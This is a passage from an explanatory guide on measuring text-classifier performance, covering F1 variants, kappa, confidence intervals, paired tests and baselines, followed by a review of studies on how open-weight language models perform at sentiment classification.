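F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so the model that flags everything gets only 0.18. F1 ignores the 340 ordinary messages that the model correctly left unflagged, which makes it more useful than accuracy for a rare label. But it doesn't show the balance between missed complaints and false alarms. A model that caught 24 complaints with 8 false alarms would also have an F1 of 0.67, although it would miss 16 complaints instead of 10.

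F1 also depends on the label. For "no complaint" the same table gives 0.96, so a report should always name the label. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, here 0.81. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) points out that the same name is also used for a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the labels first and then takes the harmonic mean. The two formulas give nearly the same result here, 0.812 and 0.815, but they can differ by as much as 0.5. Of 42 overview papers from recent classification competitions that Opitz checked, only 23.8% printed a formula, and one team prepared its system for the wrong macro-F1.

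Weighted F1, the measure used in the study of pregnancy posts, is 0.93 here. That is almost the same as accuracy, because "no complaint" gets nine tenths of the weight. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. Macro recall, the average of each label's recall, is easier to interpret because it is the accuracy the model would have if every label were equally common.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, also works between a model and the reference labels. The expected chance agreement is 80% here, so kappa is (0.925 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.625. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the reference labels:

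(30 × 340 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 40 × 360 × 350) = 0.63

Like kappa, the Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes it as particularly informative when one label is rare. Opitz is more cautious because the formula can favour models that overuse some labels. An extra error can sometimes raise a model's kappa, Matthews correlation or weighted F1. Neither kappa nor the Matthews correlation shows whether a model's errors are mostly false alarms or misses.

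| Score | The model | Always "no complaint" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 90% |
| Precision for complaints | 60% | undefined |
| Recall for complaints | 75% | 0% |
| F1 for complaints | 0.67 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Macro recall | 85% | 50% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Kappa | 0.625 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.63 | 0 by convention |

### Choosing a score for the task

When one category is rare, precision and recall for that category matter most, and the choice between models should depend on what each kind of error costs. If a missed complaint costs the company as much as ten false alarms, the model in the table costs 10 × 10 + 20 = 120 units, while the one that caught 24 complaints with 8 false alarms costs 16 × 10 + 8 = 168, although their F1 is the same. If the company can't estimate these costs, it can set a minimum recall and choose the model with the highest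 precision among those that reach it. Precision depends on how common complaints are, so the precision measured on the test set holds only for a similar mix of messages.

When there are several categories, macro-F1 and macro recall give each one equal weight, so the common ones don't dominate the score, but the average can still hide poor results on one category. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (Ali, Ahmed and Azim, 2026) tested 19 models on assigning each of 546 patients' symptom descriptions to one of five medical specialties. Two older statistical models tied at 78.6% accuracy, and their macro-F1 differed by only half a point, but one found 75% of the cases in gastroenterology, the smallest category, and the other found 62%.

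Recall for each label also reveals differences that matter in sentiment analysis. Opitz reanalysed a 2017 competition that ranked systems by their macro recall in sorting tweets into positive, negative and neutral. One of the two joint winners had recall of 88%, 51% and 65% for the three labels. The fifth-placed system had 70%, 64% and 67%, and the highest accuracy of the top eight. Anyone who doesn't know what mix of tweets to expect might reasonably prefer the fifth-placed system.

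With dozens of categories, each one may have too few texts for a reliable score of its own. If the 400 messages were spread over the 77 intents of Banking77, each intent would have about five, and a single error would move its recall by 20 points. In that case, a list of the label pairs the model confuses most often is more useful. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) did this for 41 models on voice commands with 60 possible intents. For 21 of the models, the most common confusion was labelling a request to play music as a question about music. When so many unrelated models make the same mistake, the two labels probably overlap, and the labelling rules may need to be revised.

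*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) tested models on 34 political science tasks and chose the F1 score to suit each kind of task. It used the F1 of the "yes" label for yes-or-no tasks, macro-F1 for tasks with one label out of several, and the average of the labels' F1 scores for tasks where a text could have more than one label.

Ordered categories, such as one to five stars, need a score that reflects how far each answer is from the label. For example, suppose two models each grade 100 reviews, 20 from each star grade, and both get 60 right. Model X's 40 errors are all one grade off, with as many upward as downward between each pair of neighbouring grades. Model Y labels every one-star review as five stars and every five-star review as one. Both models have an accuracy of 60% and a kappa of 0.5, but the mean absolute error, the average number of grades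 by which a model is off, is 0.4 for X and 1.6 for Y.

Quadratic weighted kappa separates X and Y even more clearly. It weights each error by the square of its size, so an error of four grades counts 16 times as much as an error of one, and then corrects for chance. X scores 0.9 and Y scores −0.6. The correction is useful because a program that always answers "three stars" has a mean absolute error of 1.2, which is better than Y's, but a weighted kappa of 0.

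### Malformed and refused answers

Leaving malformed or refused answers out of the score overstates a model's performance most when it fails on the texts that matter most. Suppose 6 of the 10 missed complaints were refusals because the customers had written threats. Recall is 30 / 40 = 75% if those six count as misses, but 30 / 34 = 88% if they are left out.

*Reliable Decision Support with LLMs* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends calculating agreement twice, once excluding invalid answers and once counting each as a disagreement. A large gap between the two figures is a warning. For someone choosing a classifier, the more useful figure is the one that matches how the finished program will handle invalid answers. If the program treats a refusal as "no complaint", a refusal on a real complaint counts as a miss. If it passes the message to a person, the refusal is extra work, and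 the report should give the number of such messages alongside precision and recall. If it retries, the test should retry too.

Averages over many tasks can hide unusable answers almost completely. When Hilbig gave the models one text at a time, only 95 of 147,825 answers were unusable. When the five local models got ten texts in one prompt, Gemma 4 26B returned unusable answers for 72% of the texts in one task, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so for 51% in another. Yet counting these failures as errors barely changed any model's average F1 over the 34 tasks. The change in average F1 from one text to ten per prompt ranged from −0.023 to +0.010 when only usable answers were scored, and from −0.025 to +0.010 when unusable answers counted as errors.

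The test can also cause failures. Ganesh and colleagues limited each model's answer to 20 tokens, and they blame that kind of limit for the very poor results of a small model that reasons before answering. Ali and colleagues found that only one of their five chat models returned its labels in the requested format. They converted the other four models' replies and checked them by hand, and every reply contained a usable label. A strict automatic format check would have rejected all four models. Testers should therefore settle the rules for reading answers on practice texts, and run the final test with the same settings as the finished program.

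### Baselines

A score means little without the scores of simpler methods on the same texts. The simplest baseline gives every text the most common label. In the study of patients' descriptions, that label was general medicine. The baseline reached 23.6% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 7.6%, because its F1 was zero for the other four specialties.

The next baseline is a keyword rule. A rule that flags any message containing words such as "refund", "broken" or "unacceptable" might catch 22 of the 40 complaints and flag 30 ordinary messages by mistake. Its accuracy of 88% is lower than that of always answering "no complaint", but it is more useful, with an F1 of 0.48 for complaints instead of zero. The language model's F1 of 0.67 should be compared with that 0.48. The rule, like the prompt, should be written before anyone sees the test set.

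A bag-of-words classifier, which learns from word counts, is harder to beat. Ali and colleagues trained several on 2,184 labelled descriptions, using counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The best, a support vector machine, reached 85.0% accuracy. The best fine-tuned encoder reached 86.3%, and the five chat models, which were given no labelled examples, scored between 88.3% and 90.3%. The chat models therefore beat the support vector machine by three to five points, but it runs on an ordinary computer and sends no patient's words to another company. Some of the texts came from public forums, so the chat models may have seen them in training. Someone with no labelled texts can't train a bag-of-words classifier and would have more reason to use a chat model.

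If the 400 messages are the only labelled ones, you can split them into five parts, train the bag-of-words classifier on four and score it on the fifth, and rotate until every message has been scored. The classifier will have only about 32 complaints to learn from each time, so it may do poorly, but that is a fair measure of what it can learn from those labels. The score also depends on how the messages are split. When Ali and colleagues repeated their test with five different splits, the support vector machine's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

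### How precise a score is

Another random sample of 400 messages would give slightly different scores. A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty this causes: intervals calculated this way contain the true figure for about 95% of samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

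The textbook interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it works poorly on small samples. If a model catches all 40 complaints, the interval has no width, as though its recall were certain to be 100%. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that on test sets of 100 texts, intervals meant to be right 95% of the time were right only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is nearly as easy to calculate. For an observed share *p* of *n* texts, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

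[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For accuracy, *p* is 0.925 and *n* is 400, so the interval runs from 89.5% to 94.7%. Its lower end is below the 90% accuracy of a program that never flags anything. For recall, *n* is only 40, the number of complaints, and the interval runs from 60% to 86%. Precision is calculated from the 50 flagged messages, and its interval runs from 46% to 72%. If the model had caught all 40 complaints, the interval for recall would run from 91% to 100%.

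To estimate a recall of about 75% to within 5 points, you need about 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 288 complaints. If one message in ten is a complaint, you have to label nearly 2,900 random messages to find that many. Halving the margin would take four times as many. You can reduce the labelling by oversampling messages that are likely to be complaints and weighting the results to correct for it. Precision takes less labelling because you only label messages the model has flagged, and about 370 of them are enough to estimate a precision of 60% to within 5 points.

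Hilbig suggests starting with 100 to 300 hand-labelled texts. That is enough to discard a bad model, but too few to measure recall precisely on a rare label. If 10% of messages are complaints, a sample of 200 would contain about 20. If the model caught 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from 53% to 89%.

These calculations assume that the messages are independent. If 400 messages come from 100 customers, and some customers write in ways that are hard for the model to classify, the test provides less information than 400 messages from different customers would. Bowyer and colleagues found that methods that ignored such groups gave intervals that were too narrow. The simplest remedy is to use one message per customer.

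The bootstrap can give a range for almost any score, including F1, which isn't a proportion and so can't be used with the Wilson formula. A program draws 400 messages at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates F1 on this new set, repeats the process, say, 10,000 times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For the complaints model the range is about 0.54 to 0.77.

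The bootstrap resamples only the texts in the test set, and on small samples its intervals tend to be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo all found this in simulations, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 texts. A much larger test set can have the same problem when a label is rare. The F1 for complaints depends on only 60 of the 400 messages: the 30 complaints the model caught, the 20 false alarms and the 10 misses. Bowyer and colleagues suggest adding one to each of the four counts in the table, drawing many sets of four proportions that would fit those counts, and calculating F1 for each set. For the 400 messages, this gives an interval of about 0.54 to 0.76, nearly the same as the bootstrap interval.

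### Comparing two models on the same texts

Suppose the first model, A, gets 370 of the 400 messages right and a second model, B, gets 376. Whether B is better depends on the messages that only one of them gets right. Say B alone is right on 14 and A alone is right on 8. The other 378 messages, which both get right or both get wrong, don't help show which model is better.

McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 if each of the 22 messages were equally likely to favour either model, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 8 or fewer heads in 22 tosses is 0.143, and doubling it to allow for a split in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.29. Equally good models would therefore produce a split this uneven in more than a quarter of such tests. The mid-p version of the test, which performed better for small samples in Arawjo's simulations, counts only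 half the probability of the exact result observed and gives 0.21. With 25 or more disagreements, many researchers use an approximation instead. They subtract one from the difference between the two counts, square the result, divide it by the sum of the counts, and compare it with a chi-square distribution.

A p-value of 0.29 doesn't show that the models are equally good. B leads by 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.9 to +3.9 points by the Bonett–Price method, which Arawjo also recommends. If the same pattern held on 1,200 messages, with 42 that only B got right and 24 that only A got right, the p-value would be about 0.04.

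The test result also doesn't depend on which messages the models disagree on. The 14 that only B labelled correctly could all be ordinary messages that A wrongly flagged, and the 8 that only A labelled correctly could all be complaints that B missed. B would then have the higher accuracy, 94%, but would catch only 22 of the 40 complaints, and its F1 would be slightly lower than A's. On the complaints alone, the split would be 8 to 0 in A's favour, with a p-value of 0.008. The test is therefore worth running separately on the rare label.

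Comparing two models' confidence intervals by eye is a poor substitute for a paired test, because it doesn't take into account that both models classified the same texts. In the study by Ali and colleagues, the intervals for Gemini (87.5% to 92.5%) and Grok (85.3% to 90.7%) overlap a good deal. But Gemini alone was right on 17 texts and Grok alone on 6, which gives a p-value of 0.035 in a paired test.

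Running several tests at once raises the chance of a false alarm, so Ali and colleagues applied Holm's correction to the four pairs of models they compared. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The corrected p-value for Gemini and Grok was 0.104, no longer significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, and Arawjo points out that trying eight models with five prompts each gives 780 pairs.

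The researchers did not test whether the difference between Gemini and the support vector machine was statistically significant, but their published scores are enough to put an upper limit on the p-value. Gemini got 493 texts right and the support vector machine 464. If they never erred on the same text, they would disagree on 135 texts, the most possible, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.016. Any overlap in their errors would make the p-value smaller. The difference is therefore probably real, although the four published tests alone might suggest that the chat models do no better than cheaper methods.

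Small gaps between the top models in a ranking are often less reliable than larger ones. Ganesh and colleagues compared the five models that scored best on 500 voice commands, and none of the ten pairwise comparisons had a p-value below 0.14.

The bootstrap can also compare two models if the program draws the same messages for both and records the difference in their scores each time. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) did this with two fine-tuned open-weight models, one less than half the size of the other. The interval for the difference in F1 ran from −0.010 to +0.050 on one dataset and from −0.003 to +0.047 on the other, so both intervals include zero. But these results cover only one training run per model, and on the second dataset three of the small model's four runs had failed to learn the task. A comparison of successful runs doesn't show that someone who trained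 the small model once would have had a good chance of getting a useless classifier.

### The best of many candidates

Luck inflates the best score among ten equally good prompts, and the inflation grows with the number of prompts. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates this with programs that guess the outcomes of 20 coin tosses. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. Among 1,000 such programs, there is an 18% chance that at least one does, and that program could be mistaken for one that predicts coin tosses.

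The same happens to real classifiers. If 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors, the best score will be about 92.9% on a test of 1,000 texts and 91.7% on a test of 3,000. If their errors are moderately correlated, the best score on 3,000 texts falls only to 91.4%. Real improvements are easy to miss among so many models. If errors are independent, a new model that was better by a statistically significant margin would match the expected best score of the others only about one time in ten.

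*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how much the winner's score is too high, on average, when the candidates are equally good. It is the noise in a single score multiplied by the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate, which is 1.54 for ten candidates. For accuracy on the 400 messages, the noise is 1.3 points, so the best of ten models that are each truly at 92.5% will score about 94.5% on average. For recall on the 40 complaints, the noise is 6.8 points, so the best of ten models with a true recall of 75% will score about 85% on average. If half the variance in the candidates' scores reflects real differences in quality, the overestimate shrinks by about 30%.

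Automatic prompt search often inflates scores on the texts used for tuning, because a program can try hundreds of wordings. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) looked at 17 prompts rewritten by such a search. They beat the original prompts by 7.9 points on the tuning texts but by only 5.2 points on new ones, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Small tuning sets can also hide differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 tuning texts right but scored 8.3 points apart on 120 new texts.

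The remedy is to keep three separate sets of labelled texts: one for improving the prompts, one for choosing among them and one for scoring the final choice. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) use this arrangement for their prompt search in *SPLICE* and note that the winning prompt's score is biased upward on the second set but not on the third. The same applies to choosing a model for each task. When Hilbig picked the best of the nine models for each of the 34 tasks, the average F1 rose from 0.668 to 0.696. He calls 0.696 an upper bound because he used the same scores to choose the models and to calculate the average.

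## What to expect from open models on sentiment

Open-weight models now sort English film reviews into positive and negative correctly about 19 times out of 20. When they rate the same kind of text on a five-step scale, they are right little more than half the time. Both results come from the University of Bonn study of September 2026, in which Deußer and colleagues tested Jev and two open models on 37 public datasets. They wrote one question template for each dataset, tried it on 20 practice texts and froze it before the test. The prompts contained no examples, and each model classified the full test portion of every dataset.

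The open models were Qwen3.8-27B, with 27.8 billion parameters, and Gemma-4-E4B, with 8 billion. The researchers switched off reasoning and read each model's answer from its next-token probabilities. Accuracy on the sentiment and emotion datasets with one label per text was as follows:

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Test texts | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 96.5% | 95.6% | 96.5% |
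| SST-2 | sentences from film reviews | 2 | 872 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | sentences from film reviews | 2 | 1,066 | 93.2% | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| Financial PhraseBank | sentences from financial news | 3 | 970 | 67.7% | 65.2% | 73.0% |
| SST-5 | sentences from film reviews | 5 | 2,210 | 57.5% | 52.8% | 57.9% |
| Emotion | social-media posts | 6 | 2,000 | 57.1% | 56.9% | 58.5% |

With two labels, the choice of model makes little difference. Qwen trails Jev by one point on SST-2, or nine sentences out of 872, and Gemma is never more than about three points behind Qwen. Someone who only needs to tell positive English reviews from negative ones can probably use a small local model.

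The researchers wrote the prompts for Jev and did not tune them for the open models, so a user who adapts the wording or lets the model reason before answering may get higher scores. However, these test collections are old and public, and the researchers advise caution about such benchmarks because the questions may have been in the models' training data.

### Why the scores fall

SST-2 and SST-5 come from the same collection of film-review sentences, but SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences and merges "very positive" with "positive" and "very negative" with "negative". Most of the fall from 95% on SST-2 to 58% on SST-5 therefore comes from the larger number of labels, not the language of the reviews. Careful readers can disagree about each of the four boundaries between neighbouring grades in SST-5.

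The models put the reviews in nearly the right order. Deußer and colleagues turned each set of probabilities into an average grade, so a sentence with a probability of 0.2 for grade 3, 0.5 for grade 4 and 0.3 for grade 5 gets 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. Spearman's rank correlation between these averages and the human grades, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated, was 0.857 for Qwen, 0.851 for Jev and 0.779 for Gemma. Jev's averages were off by half a grade. A five-grade score from such a model is good enough for ranking reviews or tracking an average, but a rule that flags only "very negative" reviews will often miss some or flag the wrong ones.

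A finer scale can be better for ranking. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had models score 5,000 film reviews on several scales and compared the scores with the ratings of 20 people, who had used a scale from −4 to 4. Scores on three-point scales matched the people's ratings least well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. If a program needs only three categories, it may still help to ask for a finer grade and merge the grades in code, choosing the cut-offs on practice texts.

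Financial PhraseBank has only three labels, yet Qwen's accuracy on it is about 26 points lower than on Rotten Tomatoes. Its labels reflect what a sentence means for an investor, even when the wording is unemotional. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) notes that researchers have used "sentiment" to mean emotion, opinion and the expected movement of a market. The paper tested which meaning the word elicits from models by having them label the same texts for sentiment, emotional tone and stance. If a prompt asks only for "sentiment", the model may apply a different meaning from the one a specialist intended.

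The low scores on Emotion have a different cause. Its labels come from the hashtags that writers attached to their own posts, and a post tagged with one feeling may show another, or none, once the hashtag is removed. A prompt can't convey which words tend to go with which hashtag. The three models differ greatly in size but scored within 1.6 points of each other, which suggests that a bigger model would not help much.

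GoEmotions was harder still. A comment in this dataset can carry any of 28 labels, and the researchers asked about each label in a separate yes-or-no question. Macro-F1 was 0.255 for Qwen, 0.243 for Jev and 0.211 for Gemma. All three models answered yes far too often because they judged each label without regard to the other 27. Adjusting the cut-off for each emotion on 1,000 labelled examples raised Qwen's score to 0.323 and Jev's to 0.353, but both are still too low for most uses.

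### The neutral label

Earlier models also showed a contrast between easy and hard sentiment tasks. *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT and other large models of the time with models of under a billion parameters, fine-tuned for each task. It covered 13 tasks on 26 datasets, with at most 500 test texts from each. The large models did well at telling positive from negative and beat the small ones when labelled examples were scarce, but the fine-tuned models did better on finer or more structured tasks.

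Since then, open models have improved so much that a 27-billion-parameter one can match a hosted service on two-label reviews. They do worse with finer labels, most clearly with the neutral label. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) used 6,381 reviews from Turkish shopping sites, which two people had labelled negative, neutral or positive. About 5,100 were used for training and the other 1,274 for testing. The trained models included BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, and several statistical models based on word counts. Six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters classified the same test reviews from a prompt alone.

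BERTurk classified 83.7% of reviews correctly, and logistic regression, one of the word-count models, got 79.6%. Qwen3-32B, the best prompted model that answered every review, got 77.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 70.8%. The published score for GPT-OSS-20B is 79.0%, but that excludes 148 reviews on which the model reasoned at length and never gave a label. Counting those as errors lowers its accuracy to 69.9%, the lowest in the study.

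BERTurk's lead over Qwen3 came entirely from the neutral reviews. BERTurk recognised 61% of the 288 neutral reviews, Qwen3 31% and Llama 16%. BERTurk classified about 85 more neutral reviews correctly than Qwen3 but 81 more reviews overall, so Qwen3 was slightly better on the positive and negative ones (90.8% against 90.4%). Most of BERTurk's errors on positive and negative reviews came from labelling them neutral. When it labelled one of them positive or negative, it was right 99.3% of the time.

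Llama classified 70% of the neutral reviews as positive. One review labeled neutral advises buyers to order a larger size because the item runs narrow, and describes the quality as middling. Someone else could fairly call that a mild complaint. Unlike the prompted models, BERTurk could learn where the two people who labeled the reviews drew the line, because it was trained on about 1,150 neutral examples.

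The test may have somewhat understated how well the prompted models can perform. The researchers stripped punctuation, numbers and common words from the reviews, and standard lists of common Turkish words include the words for "but" and "very", which matter a lot in a lukewarm review. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer one given written rules for "neutral" might close part of the gap.

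The wildfire study *Beyond What Is Visible* (2026) uses a prompt with labelling rules to be applied in a fixed order. A tweet is negative if it conveys fear, loss, danger or complaint, even when mixed with facts, and positive if it clearly expresses relief, gratitude or praise. Information, questions without clear emotion, unresolved irony and anything the model is unsure about are neutral. Rules like these settle mixed cases in advance, but labelling unsure cases neutral makes the share of neutral tweets depend partly on how often the model is unsure. The public will therefore seem calmer when the model used is unsure more often.

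Clear labels also narrow the difference between trained and prompted models. The Nepali benchmark *NEPSEE* (2026) uses three labels and keeps only texts that two people independently labeled the same way. On these texts, fine-tuned small models and commercial language models scored about the same, with macro-F1 between 0.87 and 0.90. But the excluded texts probably include many that are borderline neutral.

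### Small tools on tweets

A small model can also do well without new training if someone has already trained it on the right kind of text. WS-DL's *A Battle of Opinions* (2025), a post by a university research group, compares three free tools with six people on 100 tweets about safety in Khayelitsha, a township in South Africa. TextBlob and VADER look up words in a sentiment dictionary and apply rules. The third is a version of the encoder RoBERTa that its developers trained on about 58 million tweets and then fine-tuned for sentiment.

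The six people agreed only modestly when labelling tweets as positive, neutral or negative, with a Fleiss' kappa (a form of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.39. RoBERTa's kappa with their majority label was 0.73, compared with 0.40 for VADER and 0.37 for TextBlob. Three of the six people agreed with RoBERTa more than with any of the other five people. Merging "positive" and "neutral", which suits anyone who only needs to find complaints, raised RoBERTa's kappa with the majority to 0.88.

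A hundred tweets is a small sample. If chance agreement was about 40%, the 95% confidence interval for RoBERTa's 0.73 runs from roughly 0.61 to 0.85. The gap between RoBERTa and the dictionary tools is too wide to be luck, but the exact figures could easily change with another hundred tweets. The tweets also all concern one place and one subject, and the comparison includes no large language model.

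The encoder looks weaker on tweets from political science. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), scores from a RoBERTa model trained on Twitter correlated at 0.659 with expert ratings of 945 tweets, compared with 0.740 for Jev's scores and 0.789 for GPT-4's. Results also depend heavily on how an open model gives its answer. In the same study, Qwen3.8-27B replied to 941 of the 945 tweets in prose instead of giving a rating when its prompt contained no examples. The Bonn researchers avoided this problem by reading the probabilities of the answer codes directly.

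Dictionary tools remain popular because they are free and quick, but a researcher's choice among them can determine the result. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of online posts about social groups, reports that off-the-shelf tools classified 64.0%, 35.1% and 20.3% of the same posts as negative.

### Fine-tuning small open models on financial text

Fine-tuning used to mean training a small encoder, but it is now practical for language models with several billion parameters. In *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification*, Paredes Amorin, Python and Weisser (2025) fine-tuned three open models on financial text, DeepSeek-LLM 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, and compared them with FinBERT, an encoder already trained on financial writing. The texts came from Financial PhraseBank, FiQA (a set of financial questions and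 posts), news about gold, tweets about finance and Chinese financial news.

The training method, LoRA, keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The researchers also stored the weights in 4 bits each instead of the usual 16. Together, these methods let them do all the training on a single graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory. They drew equally from each dataset during training so that the largest would not dominate.

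Without training or examples, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek averaged 67% accuracy over the five datasets and Llama averaged 55%. Qwen's average rose to 74% with three examples in the prompt and was 73% with five. Its scores on individual datasets sometimes changed much more. On Financial PhraseBank, Qwen got 82% with no examples, 84% with three and 66% with five. The researchers picked the examples at random from the test data, so the scores with examples are a poor guide to what well-chosen examples would do.

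Llama was the weakest model before training and the best, by a small margin, after it. It reached 93% on Financial PhraseBank, 95% on gold news, 89% on tweets and 84% on FiQA. The researchers report that training on a tenth of the data gave an average of 87% across these four datasets, compared with 90% for training on all of it. A tenth would be about 2,600 sentences, which a small team could label. But a footnote to the results gives the share as 40%, or about 10,000 sentences, so the smaller figure needs checking before anyone plans a labelling budget around it.

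FinBERT got worse on gold news and tweets as its training went on, and the researchers suspect that it overfit or lost what it had learned before. BERTurk's success in Turkish suggests that this training procedure was a poor fit for FinBERT, so the result is weak evidence against encoders in general.

The trained Llama scored 93%, about 25 points more than Qwen3.8-27B scored on the same dataset in the Bonn study, though Qwen3.8-27B is newer and more than three times as large. The two studies may have used different test sentences, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. Some of it may come from the prompt, since the untrained Qwen3 8B reached 82% with a prompt that assigned it a role. The rest comes from training, which teaches the model how this dataset's labellers judged news as investors. Where labels follow a specialist's convention, training a small open model on a few thousand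 labelled texts may be a better choice than using a larger model.

### Sentiment towards a named thing

A single label for a whole text hides mixed opinions, so aspect-based sentiment analysis labels each thing the writer judges. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of it. In the easiest, the prompt names the aspect and the model chooses positive, negative or neutral, which is an ordinary narrow classification task. In the others, the model also has to find the aspects. For the sentence "The battery lasts for ever but the screen is dim", it must return the pairs battery/positive and screen/negative. In a harder version, the model must also return the words that carry the opinion, "lasts for ever" and "dim", and the hardest adds a category for each aspect.

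The large models of 2023 did worse than fine-tuned small ones on these extraction tasks. This may be partly because the scoring accepts only exact matches. A model that answers "battery" when the label is "battery life" gets no credit, even if it understood the sentence perfectly. Fine-tuning teaches a model where the labellers tend to begin and end a phrase, which is hard to convey in a prompt. Current models are much stronger, so the 2023 ranking is not a guide to how they would do.

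Anyone who knows in advance which aspects matter can avoid extraction. For example, a shop can ask the model separately about delivery, price and quality, each time with the possible answers "positive", "negative", "mixed" and "not mentioned". Because the answers come from a fixed list, the shop can score each aspect with the methods already described. "Not mentioned" needs its own score, because most reviews won't mention most aspects, and a model that assigns an opinion where there is none will distort every total.

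Asking separate questions also handles many mixed reviews, because the model has to report both the praise and the blame. Messerschmidt et al. (2026) list texts that contain both among the known weaknesses of established sentiment tools, and caution against assuming that a language model's judgment of a film review can substitute for a person's.

### Sarcasm

"Great, another cancelled tram" uses a positive word for a negative feeling, so a model has to detect the irony to label it correctly. Recent models do this well, at least when the prompt asks for it. The industry website AIMultiple tested ten models in June 2026 and found that they identified irony correctly in 82% to 91% of cases, but scored only 72% to 75% on ordinary three-way sentiment. On sentiment, MiniMax M2.7 and Kimi K2.6, from families with open weights, scored 74%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and one point below GPT 5.5.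 This is weaker evidence than a research paper with published data, but the narrow range is in line with Bonn's results, in which the label list affected the score far more than the model did.

A model that scores well at detecting irony may still misjudge the sentiment of ironic texts, because a sentiment prompt doesn't tell it to look for irony. Bojić and colleagues found that people often disagree about sarcasm, and people who disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic will also disagree about its sentiment. The labelling rules should therefore cover how to handle sarcasm. The wildfire prompt, for instance, counts sarcasm only when it is unambiguous from the text. A test set should contain enough ironic messages to score them separately, which usually means oversampling them.

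Smaller open models may have more trouble with indirect or ambiguous messages. Ochieng et al. (2026) tested models on WhatsApp messages from youth health groups in Nairobi, whose members mix languages within a message, and on versions rewritten to flip the sentiment, to see whether the models' readings changed to match. The strongest models interpreted the messages more consistently, while the smaller open-weight models were less stable when a message was ambiguous or its sentiment had changed.

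### Star ratings as labels

The star rating that often comes with a review is an imperfect label for the sentiment of the text. It records the writer's verdict on the product, and the text may express only part of that verdict. People and models that read only the text have to guess the rest.

Winter, Zacharias and Hartwig (2026), in *Using LLMs as sentiment analyzers to predict review helpfulness*, asked GPT-4 to guess the star ratings of 28,900 product reviews from their text. Its guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.763. 37% of its guesses were wrong, but only about 5% were off by two stars or more. Four smaller models that the researchers trained on such reviews did no better.

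They also showed 400 of the reviews, without the stars, to 1,063 people, each of whom read one and guessed its rating. People's guesses were further off on the reviews where GPT-4's were also further off. Some of the 37% therefore comes from information missing from the text, which no model could recover. Errors were smaller for products bought for pleasure, such as mascara, than for practical ones, such as printers. The researchers suggest that reviewers of pleasurable things use more openly evaluative words.

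A model that should report what a text conveys should be tested against labels from people who read only the text. Star ratings make such a model look worse than it is, though they are the right labels for a model meant to predict stars. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) uses both kinds of label. It does a rough check on all 17,012 of its app reviews by counting one or two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive, and notes that a five-star review can contain a specific complaint. For the main test, two people labelled 300 of the reviews without seeing the stars or the model's answers.

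*From TextBlob to LLM Agents* (Vidigal, 2026) tested 12 language models on messages to a technical support service for businesses, using the customers' own satisfaction scores as labels. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a Matthews correlation of only 0.347. About 38% of the dissatisfied customers were missed by all 12 models, because their messages were administrative requests with no emotional language. Better sentiment analysis won't find these customers, so the service would have to look at other signals, such as how long a request stayed open or how often the customer had to write again.

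## What to expect from open models on other narrow tasks

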